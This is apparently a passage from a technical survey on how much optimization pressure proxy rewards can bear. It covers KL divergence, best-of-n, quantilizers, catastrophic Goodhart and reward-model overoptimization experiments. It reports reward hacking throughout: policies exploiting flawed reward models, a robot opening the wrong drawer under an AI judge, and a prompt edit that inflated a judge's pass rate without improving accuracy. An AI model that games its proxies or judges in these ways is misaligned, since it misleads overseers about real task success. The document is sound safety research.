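Best-of-n has no explicit penalty, but several results show that it is close to the reweighted policy. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that any policy with the same KL allowance and nearly the same average score as the optimum must be close to it. In the normal example, best-of-1,000 falls 0.196 standard deviations short of the optimum's average score. By their argument, multiplying that shortfall by β = 3.44 gives its exact divergence from the reweighted policy, 0.67 nats, which is small next to the KL allowance of 5.91 nats but not negligible. In their numerical tests with random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the divergence stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

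They also proved a result about long outputs in a simplified model, where each of a text's m tokens (words or pieces of words) is drawn independently and the score is a sum over tokens. If n grows as exp(mδ), so that the allowance is δ nats per token, the divergence per token between best-of-n and the reweighted policy shrinks to zero as the text gets longer.

Independent tokens are a poor model of language. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) proved the same convergence for outputs where each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text, which is much closer to how language models work. The score must still be a sum of local terms, so the result can cover a penalty on repetition but not a test that a program passes or fails as a whole.

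For a single choice with continuous scores, the two policies are exactly equal only if scores have a maximum and become exponentially rarer below it. A normal distribution doesn't have this shape, so a gap remains in the example.

These limits are less informative about practice than "asymptotically equivalent" might suggest. The number of draws has to grow exponentially with length, so 10,000 tokens at 0.01 nats each would require e¹⁰⁰ draws, about 3 × 10⁴³. The total divergence can also grow while the divergence per token shrinks to zero. In the normal example it does, though very slowly, reaching roughly 2 nats at e¹⁰⁰ draws. Mroueh gives a bound for finite n, but it requires bounded scores and contains a factor that grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, so it may guarantee little when optimization pressure is strong.

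Other results concern the win rate, the chance that an optimized output beats a single draw from the base policy. For best-of-n without ties, it is n/(n + 1), because the rival draw wins only if it is the best of all n + 1. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) calculates the highest win rate any policy could reach with the same KL. Best-of-n is always within one percentage point of this maximum, and the gap is largest at n = 2. The policy that reaches the maximum reweights exponentially by the percentile instead of the raw score, so it differs from π\*. Best-of-n can therefore have an almost optimal win rate even when its average score is noticeably below the optimum.

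The number of draws alone doesn't determine how close a sampling method comes to the reweighted policy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) analyses a softer version of best-of-N that draws N candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities that increase exponentially with the score. A strictness parameter sets how strongly the pick favours high scores. As strictness increases, the method turns into ordinary best-of-N. If strictness is fixed, the method approaches the reweighted policy as N grows. With scores between 0 and 1 and a strictness of 1, even 1,000 candidates produce at most 1.0 nat of KL. *ExpBoN* (2026) proves that another randomized variant approaches the reweighted policy's average score exponentially fast in N, whereas the earlier bound on the softer version's gap shrank only in proportion to 1/N.

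### Adding up over steps

KL accumulates over a policy's sequence of choices. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. Lambert explains that engineers estimate a language model's KL by sampling a text from the trained model, adding up the log probabilities of its tokens under the trained model and under the reference model, and subtracting the second total from the first. For an agent, the probabilities of the outside world's responses cancel out as long as the responses follow the same rules under both policies, so only the agent's own choices contribute to the KL.

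A hypothetical agent run of 10,000 tokens that averages 0.01 nats per token has a total KL of 100 nats, about 17 times that of best-of-1,000. By the best-of-n formula, matching it would take more than 10⁴³ draws. But 0.01 nats is a tiny change, about the same as going from choosing equally between two words to choosing one of them 57% of the time. An agent could accumulate 100 nats through slight habits of phrasing that don't affect whether its program passes the tests.

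Measuring KL on the final result instead of the tokens avoids this. If the base policy passes the tests on a quarter of its attempts, the KL for passing or failing cannot exceed 1.39 nats, however long the run. The token-level and result-level figures are both correct, since reducing the full text to its result discards information. The result-level figure is closer to what people mean by pressure on the proxy, but like bits of selection, it depends on how finely one describes the results.

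KL divergence adds up over independent decisions, as bits of selection do. If an ad ranker applied 5.91 nats on each page view, 17 independent page views would total about 100 nats. A KL figure therefore needs a stated unit, such as a token, a decision or a task.

Systems with the same KL, measured in the same unit, can behave very differently. In experiments by Gui and colleagues with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, some training methods produced responses nearly twice as long on average as those from other methods with similar win rates, and the measured KL was a poor indicator of these changes. They add that KL is difficult to estimate from a limited sample of texts. KL is also a misleading way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found.

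### Where no base policy exists

The KL formula divides by the base policy's probability, so the KL is infinite if the optimized system ever does something to which the base policy gives zero probability, as *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* notes. A language model normally gives every token at least some probability, so this problem is rare when comparing two versions of the same model. It occurs when developers give the trained agent a tool that the base model did not have, or when the software that samples from the base model cuts off unlikely tokens.

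The problem is much more common with systems that do not choose at random. Suppose the baseline for an ad ranker is last month's model, which always picks the same ad for a given page view. The KL for that page view is zero if the new model picks the same ad and infinite if it picks any other, even one that scored almost as high. A baseline that picks uniformly at random from 1,000 eligible ads gives a finite KL, but it is 6.91 nats for any ranker that always picks a single ad, including one that always picks the worst ad.

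A trading system may have no base policy, so somebody has to invent one, such as choosing random positions within the firm's risk limits. If positions are continuous, a system that settles on one exact value has infinite KL from that base policy. Rounding to 100 equally likely sizes gives 4.6 nats for the same trade, and rounding to 10,000 gives 9.2 nats. Bits of selection are easier to measure here because they require a baseline distribution of proxy scores, such as the backtested profits of a set of rules, but not a probability for every action the system might take.

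### What a best-of-n equivalent has to match

A best-of-n equivalent, such as "this training was like keeping the best of 1,000 attempts", is easier to picture than "5.91 nats". The comparison is incomplete, though, unless we specify the quantity on which the training and best-of-n match. The exponentially reweighted policy in the normal example has exactly the same KL as best-of-1,000, but matching it to best-of-n on other quantities gives very different values of n.

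| Quantity to match | Best of 1,000 | Reweighted policy | Best-of-n equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 5.91 nats | 5.91 nats | 1,000 |
| Win rate against one base draw | 99.90% | 99.25% | about 130 |
| Chance of scoring at least 3 standard deviations | 74% | 67% | about 820 |
| Average proxy score, in standard deviations | 3.24 | 3.44 | about 2,000 |
| Average bits of selection | 10.8 | 12.4 | about 3,100 |
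| Chance of scoring at least 4 standard deviations | 3.1% | 29% | about 10,700 |

The disagreement comes from the shapes of the two distributions. The best of 1,000 draws nearly always scores between 2.5 and 4.5, while the reweighted policy keeps the full width of the original bell curve. It therefore produces more mediocre outputs, which lower its win rate, and far more extreme ones. The last row is the relevant one for extreme proxy scores. In that row, a policy with the KL of best-of-1,000 behaves like best-of-10,700.

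For agents whose attempts either pass or fail, the success rate is the natural quantity to match. If the base policy passes with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose training raises the pass rate on some task from 1% to 50%. Taking the best of 69 attempts by the base policy would do equally well, if the test reliably identifies a passing attempt. If the base policy had passed 10% of the time, 7 attempts would have been enough.

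The formula for continuous scores, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives the wrong n here because it overstates the KL of best-of-n when the only outcomes are pass and fail. Raising the pass rate from 1% to 50% has a KL of 1.61 nats, which the formula equates to about 13 attempts, but the base policy would need 69 attempts to reach 50%. A trained agent has no best-of-n equivalent if it solves a task that the base policy can never solve.

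## How much pressure a proxy can bear in theory

Theory gives a safe limit in bits for one kind of optimizer, the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a base policy by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by its probability under the base policy. If the base policy imitates human traders and q is 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring 1% of what those traders might do.

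### Limiting every action at once

Actions in the top fraction q become 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, and the rest are never chosen. Expected harm therefore can't rise by more than a factor of 1/q. According to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's result, choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as following the base policy, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

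The bound holds for any proxy, even a worthless or perverse one, and it covers harms that nobody has thought of. It is also the best guarantee of its kind because, as *when to use quantilization* explains, a strategy that puts much more weight on some action fails if all the hidden harm lies in that action.

Best-of-n has a matching factor of n, since it can't make any output more than n times as likely as a single draw does.

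A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection than quantilization. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, has a KL of exactly 20 bits from its base policy, but other policies with the same KL can be far more dangerous. Suppose an agent's base policy wipes a customer's database once in a billion tasks, and the proxy scores that outcome highest. The table gives the highest probability that outcome can reach.

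| Pressure | Quantilizer with q = 2^(−bits), or best of 2^(bits) draws | Any policy within the same KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.000000002 | 0.04 |
| 10 bits | 0.000001 | 0.37 |
| 20 bits | 0.001 | 0.70 |

Making a one-in-a-billion event certain takes about 30 bits of KL divergence, and making it happen 70% of the time takes roughly 70% of that. A KL limit restricts only an average, so a policy can use all the divergence it is allowed on one terrible action.

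If the customer will tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of losing the database, the quantilizer can apply up to about 10 bits of optimization. This is a danger threshold, but calculating it requires knowing the base probability. Confirming by sampling, with 95% confidence, that the base probability is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion runs, all of them harmless.

The post on quantilization also shows how to trade proxy score against hidden loss. If the base policy's average hidden loss is k, the quantilizer guarantees a true value of at least its average proxy score minus k/q. The following figures assume normally distributed proxy scores and use their standard deviation as the unit. With k = 0.001, the best guarantee comes from choosing among the top 0.33%, or 8.2 bits. The proxy gain is then 3.0 and the hidden loss is at most 0.3. With k = 0.1, the best choice is the top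 18%, or 2.4 bits. At 20 bits, the proxy gain is about 5, but the hidden loss could exceed 1,000 even with k = 0.001.

This guarantee assumes that the hidden effects are all harms. Ordinary actions may instead have large hidden benefits and large hidden harms that roughly cancel. A quantilizer could then keep the harms without the benefits. The post concludes that if both are unlimited, only exact imitation of the base policy keeps any guarantee.

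MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. When harm adds up decision by decision, the total still grows by at most a factor of 1/q. But when harm comes from a particular combination of decisions, the factors multiply. For example, a trading system whose base policy buys or sells by coin flip can at most double the probability of either order, but over 30 orders it can make one particular sequence about a billion times as likely. A safe limit on each decision therefore may not prevent harm from an ad ranker when the harm depends on what a person sees over a year, or from an agent whose harmless-looking steps combine into a harmful plan.

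### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

The quantilizer bound holds for any proxy. Knowing more about a proxy's errors may allow more pressure, and the most important thing to know is how common very large errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as the true value V plus an error X. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

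They proved that if the base policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. To construct one, they pick a very high score t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average, because the policy scores at least t with probability c/t. The KL is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability increased. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks towards zero as t rises.

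Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% lifts the average by about 15, or 17 standard deviations, and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If scores were normally distributed, the gain at that divergence would be at most √(2·KL), or 0.024 standard deviations.

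If the true value is light-tailed, such a small KL divergence can hardly change its average. The proxy score can then grow without limit while the average true value barely changes, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The result applies to language models because they generate text only by appending tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

The theorem is weaker than the name "catastrophic Goodhart" suggests. The true value ends up no better than the base policy's, which wastes the optimization but doesn't mean the policy has crossed a danger threshold. The theorem also proves only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the KL would more likely grow together, and the true value might grow too. They are more worried about developers who hold KL at a fixed level, because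 a policy could then free up KL for rare but extreme errors by making its other outputs worse.

They proved similar results for simple selection, where one keeps only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of a lighter-tailed true value, the average true value eventually returns to the base level as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and its tail is lighter than any exponential, the average true value rises without limit, provided the true value has no maximum.

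The difference may not appear until the pressure is high. In the table, the true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and the normal error has the same variance.

| Outputs kept | Bits | Average true value, heavy-tailed error | Average true value, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 3.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 27,000 | 14.7 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
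| 1 in 27 million | 24.7 | 0.01 | 4.2 |

An engineer who tested both proxies at 3 bits of pressure would see almost no difference. At 15 bits, one proxy would have lost nearly all its benefit while the other was still improving. The second proxy has no danger threshold, because more pressure always increases its benefit.

That favourable result requires the error to be independent of the true value as well as light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is normal with variance 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every true value, and its errors are light-tailed. But the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so strong selection again returns the average true value to the base level.

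To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two openly available reward models, which score text during training from human feedback. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. A smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were also roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would give a policy a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, but would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

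The tests suggest light-tailed errors in these models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light tails also don't explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true reward fall under pressure. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in their reward models depended on the true value, for instance because features that raise the score by mistake also make the text worse. If so, the independence assumption fails in practice, and measuring the proxy's tails will not reveal a safe level of pressure.

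Giving the proxy a maximum, as a test with a pass mark does, rules out catastrophic Goodhart. This is awkward for trading, where returns are heavy-tailed, because an agent whose rewards are clipped to a fixed range has no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses, as Kwa and colleagues point out. A maximum on the proxy also doesn't limit the harm an agent can do. An agent that passes every test and also wipes the database gets the same score as one that only passes the tests.

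### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that correctly rewards some of the attributes people value but omits others, when limited resources force trade-offs among them. It proves that if optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because the optimizer can raise the proxy by shifting any resources left in that attribute to the ones it rewards.

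The paper's example is a system that recommends content. People value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four levels can sum to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. The total is then 14.1, which is a real but limited loss.

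The loss can be unlimited only if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough and the trade-offs get worse as optimization continues. Formally, the second condition is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below any level you choose. This holds, for example, when each attribute's benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, the benefits and resource use of different attributes add up, and the resources needed to raise an attribute by one unit never approach zero.

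Suppose two attributes have levels that must sum to zero, and an attribute at level s contributes −e^(−s) to utility. With both at zero, utility is −2. If the proxy counts only the first attribute, the optimizer raises it and lowers the second. At levels of 5 and −5, utility is about −148, and at 10 and −10 it is about −22,000, while the proxy rises from −1 to almost zero. An optimizer can therefore reduce utility without limit while raising the proxy by less than 1.

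The theorem holds for any algorithm that keeps raising the proxy towards its highest value, but it describes only where the process ends. Pressure in the model is elapsed time, with no conversion to bits or nats, so the theorem can't be used to decide when to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do show that small improvements are safe when the proxy counts the attributes that currently give the most benefit per unit of resources and the optimizer doesn't waste resources. People can then change the proxy as conditions change, provided the optimizer moves slowly compared with how quickly they react. In this model the safe limit is on speed, which none of the four candidate measures captures. An ad platform whose engineers revise the proxy every month might safely apply pressure that would be dangerous if they left the proxy unchanged for ten years.

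Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain to be safe for an extremely capable optimizer. They measure this in bits of information in the proxy, which are different from bits of selection. Their lower bound is the product of two factors. The first grows as good outcomes become rarer among those that pursuing an arbitrary goal would produce. The second is the inverse of the chance that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome, because a proxy is no help if only unattainable outcomes satisfy it.

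For example, suppose a true reward below 0.5 counts as catastrophic, arbitrary goals yield about 0.001, and the most attainable outcome is possible in one environment in a billion. The proxy must then contain at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes, because they think specifying even one outcome might take terabytes. The two figures differ because they assume different rarities for safe outcomes, which nobody has measured. Their main theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They argue that the requirement stays large when a system can generalize within groups of similar outcomes, but leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

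They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information people can supply, some proxy and some positive level of pressure will let the optimizer do better than the best policy chosen without any information, as long as some such policies turn out better than others. Pressure here is the weight on the proxy relative to a KL penalty. The theorem doesn't give the right weight, which also depends on the proxy's units.

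### The angle between proxy and true reward

Karwowski and colleagues come closer to a usable stopping rule. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a many-dimensional shape with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's average reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The proxy's error is then the angle between its direction and that of the true reward.

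An optimizer that always climbs the proxy as steeply as possible first moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face of the shape, it can't go further that way, so it moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy. This may lower the true reward. Each later turn could also lower it, and the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance, so a fall in true reward becomes more likely as pressure increases.

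Suppose we know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, but not in which direction. Karwowski and colleagues proved that one should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

For example, suppose the proxy's vector has length 1 and moving along a face gains 0.44 of proxy reward per unit of distance. If θ is 10 degrees, sin θ is 0.17, which is less than 0.44, so continuing will raise every true reward consistent with what we know. If θ is 45 degrees, sin θ is 0.71, and some of those true rewards would fall, so the optimizer must stop. The threshold is about 26 degrees, where sin θ equals 0.44.

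The rule sets a minimum on how quickly the proxy improves as behaviour changes, and two systems with the same KL could be on opposite sides of that minimum. Doubling every proxy score doubles both sides of the inequality, so the rule doesn't depend on the proxy's units, and it doesn't refer to bits, nats or operations.

The rule is cautious because it stops when any of the possible true rewards would fall, even if most would rise. In the experiments, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on θ, and it may give no protection if the real angle is larger than that limit. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the way the proxy was learned or from expensive expert judgments. That might be feasible for a narrow task, but experts can't easily judge the rare situations where an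 agent would do the most damage.

A proxy reward at a small angle to the true reward can still be unsafe to optimize. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an environment with a goal and a state that is useful only for reaching it. The proxy gives a large reward M at the goal and mistakenly gives M/20 for being in the useful state. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time elsewhere before it can return. If the round trip takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns about M/1,000 per step, while staying in the useful state earns M/20. The optimal policy for the proxy therefore never goes to the goal. If all other rewards are zero, the angle between the true and proxy rewards is only about 3 degrees.

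### Why distance alone gives no threshold

When the proxy's errors have a known range, KL does limit how much worse they can get. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, considers the average amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward. If the error always lies in an interval of width M, moving from the base policy to a new one can change this average by at most

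M√(KL/2)

with KL in nats. The reasoning has two steps. The average of a quantity with range M can change by at most M times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that this distance is at most √(KL/2).

At 0.02 nats, the bound allows the average error to change by up to a tenth of M. At 2 nats it allows a change of M, which is the largest change possible anyway, so from there on the bound is uninformative. By the formula for continuous scores, best-of-19 reaches 2 nats, and most of the optimizers that people worry about are far beyond that. Even below 2 nats, the bound limits only the change in the proxy's error, so it doesn't guarantee that the true reward will rise.

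Wahi then shows that a smaller KL divergence does not always mean less error. A base policy chooses among three outputs with equal probability. All three are worthless, but the proxy mistakenly gives the second a score of 1. One optimizer can stay at the base policy or move to a distant alternative, and another can stay there or move to a nearby one.

| Policy | Probabilities of the three outputs | KL from base, in nats | Average overstatement by the proxy |
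|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Distant alternative | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Nearby alternative | 0.333, 0.40, 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The nearby policy is more exploitable than the distant one, although its KL is about a twentieth as large, because it moves towards the flawed output while the distant policy moves away from it. No value is lost in this example because every output is worthless, but it still shows that we can't use KL to rank optimizers by how badly a proxy might mislead them.

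Wahi proves that if one optimizer can reach every policy that another can, the first optimizer's worst possible error is at least as large as the second's. This can help to compare two versions of the same agent, one with more tools than the other, but it doesn't help to compare an agent with an ad ranker, because neither can do everything the other can.

How much pressure a proxy can bear also depends on how the optimizer searches, even with the same base policy and proxy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, the usual family of methods for training language models by reinforcement learning. In its simplified model, an output's influence on training is proportional to its current probability. Proxy errors on very improbable outputs therefore make almost no difference for a limited time, though this guarantee weakens exponentially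 as training continues. Best-of-n has no such delay. If a worthless output has a base probability of one in a million and the highest proxy score, best-of-n with a million draws returns it 63% of the time.

Shang and colleagues also found that some proxy errors help training. Policy gradient can get stuck for a very long time on common but mediocre outputs. A proxy that wrongly gives those outputs a low score can keep training from stalling on them, so the true reward rises faster than it would if the developers trained on the true reward itself. Best-of-n never gets stuck this way, so it doesn't benefit from such errors.

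The danger threshold therefore depends on the proxy, the optimizer and the base policy from which the optimizer starts. Twenty bits could be too much for a coding agent under best-of-n but not for the same agent under policy gradient, or after its developers add one more test.

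## Controlled experiments with different optimizers

Finding the point at which a proxy stops helping takes many measurements of the true objective, and human judgments are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as true. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score.

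Under both methods the gold score rose and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these curves fit the results:

best-of-n: gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how quickly the true objective improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Each method has its own α and β. By these formulas, the gold score peaks and then falls back to its starting value, which happens at four times the peak's KL for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

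The researchers chose the formula for the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000 draws, or 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable because it has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small changes.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimization pressure. The size of the optimized model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model and a 1.2-billion-parameter model peaked at almost the same KL, although the larger one started with better answers and gained less. Two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule.

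Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold score. If the noise is normally distributed and independent of the gold score, with a third of its variance, each extra point of proxy score brings three quarters of a point of gold score on average, however high the proxy score goes. The researchers think the fall comes mainly from extremal failure, in which optimization produces answers unlike those they trained the proxy on.

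### Proxy score as a measure of pressure

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold score and before the gold score began to fall. Best-of-n stays close to the base policy, since doubling the number of draws adds at most 0.69 nats. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in steps, each starting where the last one ended. If the steps all point roughly the same way, KL grows with the square of their number, so twice as many steps means four times the KL. Some of that movement is unrelated to the proxy.

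Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize. They suggest using the proxy score instead, because both methods directly raise it. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, and later reached a higher peak.

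One comparison in the researchers' own data favours KL. When they added KL penalties of different strengths to reinforcement learning, the penalized runs reached a higher proxy score at a given KL, but their gold scores were no better. KL therefore predicted the gold score in this case, while the proxy score was misleading. The researchers warn that the result may depend on their training settings. Still, it suggests using KL to compare runs of the same method and proxy score to compare different methods.

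An exact calculation by Wahi provides a check on how far matching on proxy score can be trusted. It uses five possible outputs and no language model. The outputs have base probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, and true values of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Proxy A scores the two rarest outputs highest, although they are mediocre or bad, while proxy B scores the most common output highest, although it is worthless.

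Wahi compares three optimizers. The first reweights all outputs exponentially by proxy score, and the second is best-of-n. The third stands in for changing a prompt and can shift probability only along one fixed direction, up to a limit. The table uses Wahi's distributions and groups optimizers with similar proxy scores.

| Optimizer | Proxy | Proxy score | KL, in nats | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
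| None | A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Reweighting | A | 0.79 | 1.19 | 0.67 |
| Best of 9 | A | 0.79 | 1.21 | 0.68 |
| Prompt stand-in | A | 0.79 | 1.22 | 0.60 |
| Stronger reweighting | A | 0.92 | 2.66 | 0.40 |
| Best of 51 | A | 0.92 | 2.73 | 0.39 |
| None | B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Best of 3 | B | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Prompt stand-in | B | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Reweighting and best-of-n give nearly the same true value whenever their proxy scores match, which agrees with the language-model experiments. The prompt stand-in gives noticeably less true value under proxy A, although its proxy score and KL are almost identical to theirs. It puts 11% of its probability on the rarest and most overrated output, compared with 4% for best-of-9. Under proxy B, a KL of less than half a nat removes most of the true value, while under proxy A a KL of more than one nat doubles it.

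Unlike proxy scores, bits of selection don't depend on the proxy's units. But when the proxy and base policy are fixed, two outputs with equal scores have equal bits. The finding that results from different optimization methods line up more closely by proxy score than by KL is therefore also some evidence for bits of selection, though only within a single proxy.

A very small change can also greatly raise a proxy score. Wahi reports that an edit to a production prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edited prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary but did not improve the accuracy of the defects identified.

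### How often more pressure does harm

Overoptimization is common but not inevitable. The 19.3% rate that Karwowski and colleagues found comes from 30,400 data points, covering grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, branching trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew a true reward and a second, unrelated reward at random, and used ten mixtures of the two as proxies. The rate depends on how the rewards were chosen, and falls in the true reward would have been rarer if they had used only mixtures close to it. The 19.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often proxies fail in deployed systems.

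Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study the same question for methods that choose among finished answers. The hacking threshold is their term for the setting beyond which the true reward falls. Suppose an answer's true value equals its proxy percentile, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. A single draw is worth 0.45 on average, and picking the highest proxy score from 4 draws raises the average to 0.62. With 50 draws the average is only 0.07, because the pick nearly always comes from the worthless 5%. The threshold in this example is 4 draws, or 0.64 nats.

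A similar test used 60,000 answers to one prompt and a proxy built to agree with the true score except at the top, where the true score fell as the proxy rose. Even when this affected only the top 5% of answers, a softer choice among the candidates gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n with roughly 50 or more draws.

In a more realistic experiment, an established reward model provided the true scores for 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained small proxy models on its preferences, in some cases after adding errors to 25% of the labels. With some proxies, the true score rose and then fell as selection increased. When a proxy conflicted with the true score throughout, it was best not to select at all.

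Khalaf and colleagues list four ways the average true reward can change as optimization pressure increases: it can rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall steadily. They state a theorem that this average has at most one turning point under best-of-n. The theorem holds if the true value changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises, but their statement omits that condition. Without it, the average can have two turning points. For example, if answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles and in the top 0.01% are worth 1 and all others are worth 0, the average is 0.40 for a single draw, 0.60 for the best of 3, about 0.01 for the best of 100, and almost 1 for the best of 100,000.

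A test that finds a single peak, or no peak, doesn't show what happens at higher pressure. The true value could fall again, and that later fall might be the serious one. The method for locating the threshold also needs a sample of true scores. Developers can use it when they have an accurate judge that is too expensive to run on every answer, but not when nobody can measure the true objective.

### Equal distance, different failures

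In *CRITICHACK* (October 2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues changed the proxy while holding the starting policy, the training method and the distance moved nearly constant. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In eight training runs, the score came from Robometer, an AI model that judges success from camera images. In eight others, it came from the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened. They counted successes and "wrong-object failures", in which the robot pulled open a different drawer.

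| Training score | KL per decision, in nats | Change in success, in percentage points | Change in wrong-object failures, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 2.46 | +10.0 | +10.2 |
| Simulator's record | 2.33 | +14.5 | +1.9 |

The two groups of policies moved almost equally far from the starting policy, so distance can't explain why one group opened the wrong drawer so much more often. With a fixed proxy, though, failures did increase with distance. In a separate set of Robometer runs from a different starting policy, wrong-object failures rose by 0.7 points at a distance of 0.46 nats per decision, 2.0 points at 1.01 nats and 3.8 points at 2.15 nats.

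This happens because Robometer gives the starting policy's wrong-drawer attempts an average score of 0.61, nearly as high as the 0.64 it gives successes. Most failed attempts achieve little and score close to zero, which brings the average over all attempts down to 0.32. Gentle exponential reweighting makes an outcome more common if its average score is above the overall average, so successes and wrong-drawer attempts both increase, while attempts that achieve little become less common. A developer who watched only the success rate would think training had gone well.

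Luo and colleagues also used this reasoning to predict the size of the changes. They reweighted the starting policy's recorded attempts until the average Robometer score had risen as much as it did in training, which amounts to matching on proxy score. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. The measured rises were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The method was much less accurate for a proxy that combined Robometer with a trained success checker, predicting a 27.7-point rise in success when the actual rise was 15.5 points.

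The simpler yes-or-no prediction did better. In nine studies, it was right about whether training on the proxy would produce more wrong-object failures than training on the true objective. The researchers made seven of those predictions before training. In a cube-stacking task, for instance, they identified one of three arrangements as risky. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and lowered it to zero in the other two.

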